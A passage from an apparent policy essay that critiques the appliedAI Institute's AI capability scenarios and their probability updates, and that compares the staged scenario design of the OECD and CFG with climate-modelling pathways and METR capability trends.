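The institute planned for its first stage to go out of date. It promised monthly monitoring, a quarterly review of the probabilities and a new edition each year. Certain events are supposed to prompt a review of the evidence within two weeks, and the institute will publish an explanation if a probability moves by more than five percentage points. (Plateau could fall from 5 percent to zero without reaching that threshold.)

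The web edition of the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), last updated on 6 August, is still version 1.0 and still gives 5, 50 and 45 percent. The original paper says that the evidence has shifted towards Accelerated since "previous assessments", but it gives no earlier figures for comparison.

At least one of the institute's triggers had arguably been met by then. Under the institute's scheme, reports from several laboratories that AI writes most of their code should shift the odds towards Accelerated, and the web edition cites such reports for Anthropic and OpenAI. Another trigger in the March paper was a METR time horizon above 24 hours, and METR reported 27 hours in November. The paper started from 6 hours 34 minutes and assumed a doubling every seven months, which would give about 16 hours after nine months. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the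 comparison is only rough.

It is still hard to see how Plateau, which the paper defines as marginal improvement on the models of early 2026, could come true as written. Removing it and rescaling the other two gives 53 percent for Continued Pace and 47 percent for Accelerated. If the results of 2026 were also twice as likely under Accelerated as under Continued Pace, the odds would go from 50:45 to 50:90, which is 36 percent for Continued Pace and 64 percent for Accelerated. The factor of two is invented, but a revision of that size would move the five emergency measures from less likely than not to more likely than not. The update system was meant to catch changes of this sort.

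### Where the comparison with climate fails

Staging needs a first variable that everybody measures in the same way. A forcing of 4.5 watts per square metre means the same thing to every climate researcher, but "Continued Pace" doesn't have a fixed meaning even within the appliedAI paper. Under Continued Pace, the paper projects scores of 90 percent or more on SWE-bench, a test of whether AI can fix real software faults. Elsewhere it treats a score above 90 percent as a sign of Accelerated, so a result of 92 percent would fit both scenarios.

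Without a common unit of capability, a matrix for AI can't sort scenarios the way van Vuuren and colleagues intended. The OECD, the UK government and CFG all measure capability differently, so nobody can say with confidence which of the UK scenarios belongs in the same row as Progress Continues.

Staging worked for climate even though society produces the greenhouse gases, so the fact that investment and policy help to produce AI capability isn't another reason the comparison fails. Staging was possible because the climate responds to the forcing and, to a good approximation, to nothing else about the society behind it. If *T* is the climate, *F* the forcing and *S* the society, then P(*T* | *F*, *S*) ≈ P(*T* | *F*). Soot and cleared forests can change local rainfall in ways that total forcing doesn't show, but the approximation is good enough for a modeller to ignore the society.

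AI capability doesn't separate the two sides nearly as well. At the same level of capability, the number of copies at work, the demand for electricity and the danger from criminals all depend on who can run the systems and at what cost. A second-stage team would therefore need to know how the world reached that level before it could start. The team would depend less on the rest of the scenario if the first stage fixed the price of running a system and who has access to it, as well as what the system can do.

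Society also influences AI much faster than it influences the climate. Warming changes governments' emissions policies over decades, whereas an American rule on chips may, within a year or two, double the time between a Chinese laboratory's releases. The appliedAI Institute leaves regulation out of its drivers because it thinks regulation affects deployment and not basic capability. Yet it also says that the only plausible way to a plateau is an outside shock, such as a serious accident or a geopolitical crisis, and one of its triggers is a regulator stopping frontier development. The probability of its slowest projection therefore depends on events that its drivers exclude.

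AI researchers could borrow the climate researchers' solution. In the climate matrix, the row gives the forcing a world reaches after any policy has taken effect, and the shared policy assumption describes how it got there. The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario could work the same way, with one version for each cause of the plateau. All the versions would have the same capability scores, and every team studying a plateau enforced by treaty would use the same treaty. This would give the OECD's experts the rule their proposal lacked for context that affects capability.

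### Whether the second stage can arrive in time

AI passes a capability scenario set at *f* times the present level after *d* × log₂(*f*) months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. The OECD's figure for stalled progress was one doubling above its starting point, and AI passed it before publication. If METR's figure of 27 hours in November 2026 doubles every 3.6 months, AI would pass the OECD's 2030 level for Progress Slows (58 hours) in about March 2027 and its level for Progress Continues (585 hours) in about March 2028. These dates are rough, and the trend could slow.

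The OECD took eleven months to go from its experts' discussion of the design to publishing the first stage. If a second stage started in December 2026 and took as long, it would come out in November 2027, when two of the four main scenarios would already be behind the software systems on sale. An eight-year delay, like the one between the climate pathways and the model results, would be far too long.

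Doing everything at once, as the appliedAI Institute did, removes the delay before the first edition, but the study still has to be kept current. New probabilities are easy to carry through to the measures, but a new definition of Plateau would mean rewriting the effects in all ten areas. The institute's web edition in August still relied on test scores from early in the year.

The IPCC's 2021 report partly avoided the problem of dates by describing many effects by level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of the year it is reached. An AI team could likewise describe the period in which AI first does a month of software work reliably, and vary access, adoption and regulation across its scenarios. If that period arrived two years early, the descriptions of hospitals, courts and labour markets would need correcting but would still be of some use. Ministries would still need a separate forecast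 of the date, because they would plan differently with two years to train inspectors than with ten.

The second stage can also look for policies instead of more detailed worlds, as CFG's *AI Preparedness* does. It starts from the five scenarios CFG published in 2025 and identifies twenty policy options for Europe that it considers robust. A policy that does well in both Plateau and Take-off may still work if the training figures for either are wrong, since the choice doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI is in a given year. But a policy's robustness depends on which scenarios it was tested against, and CFG's five don't include one with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse.
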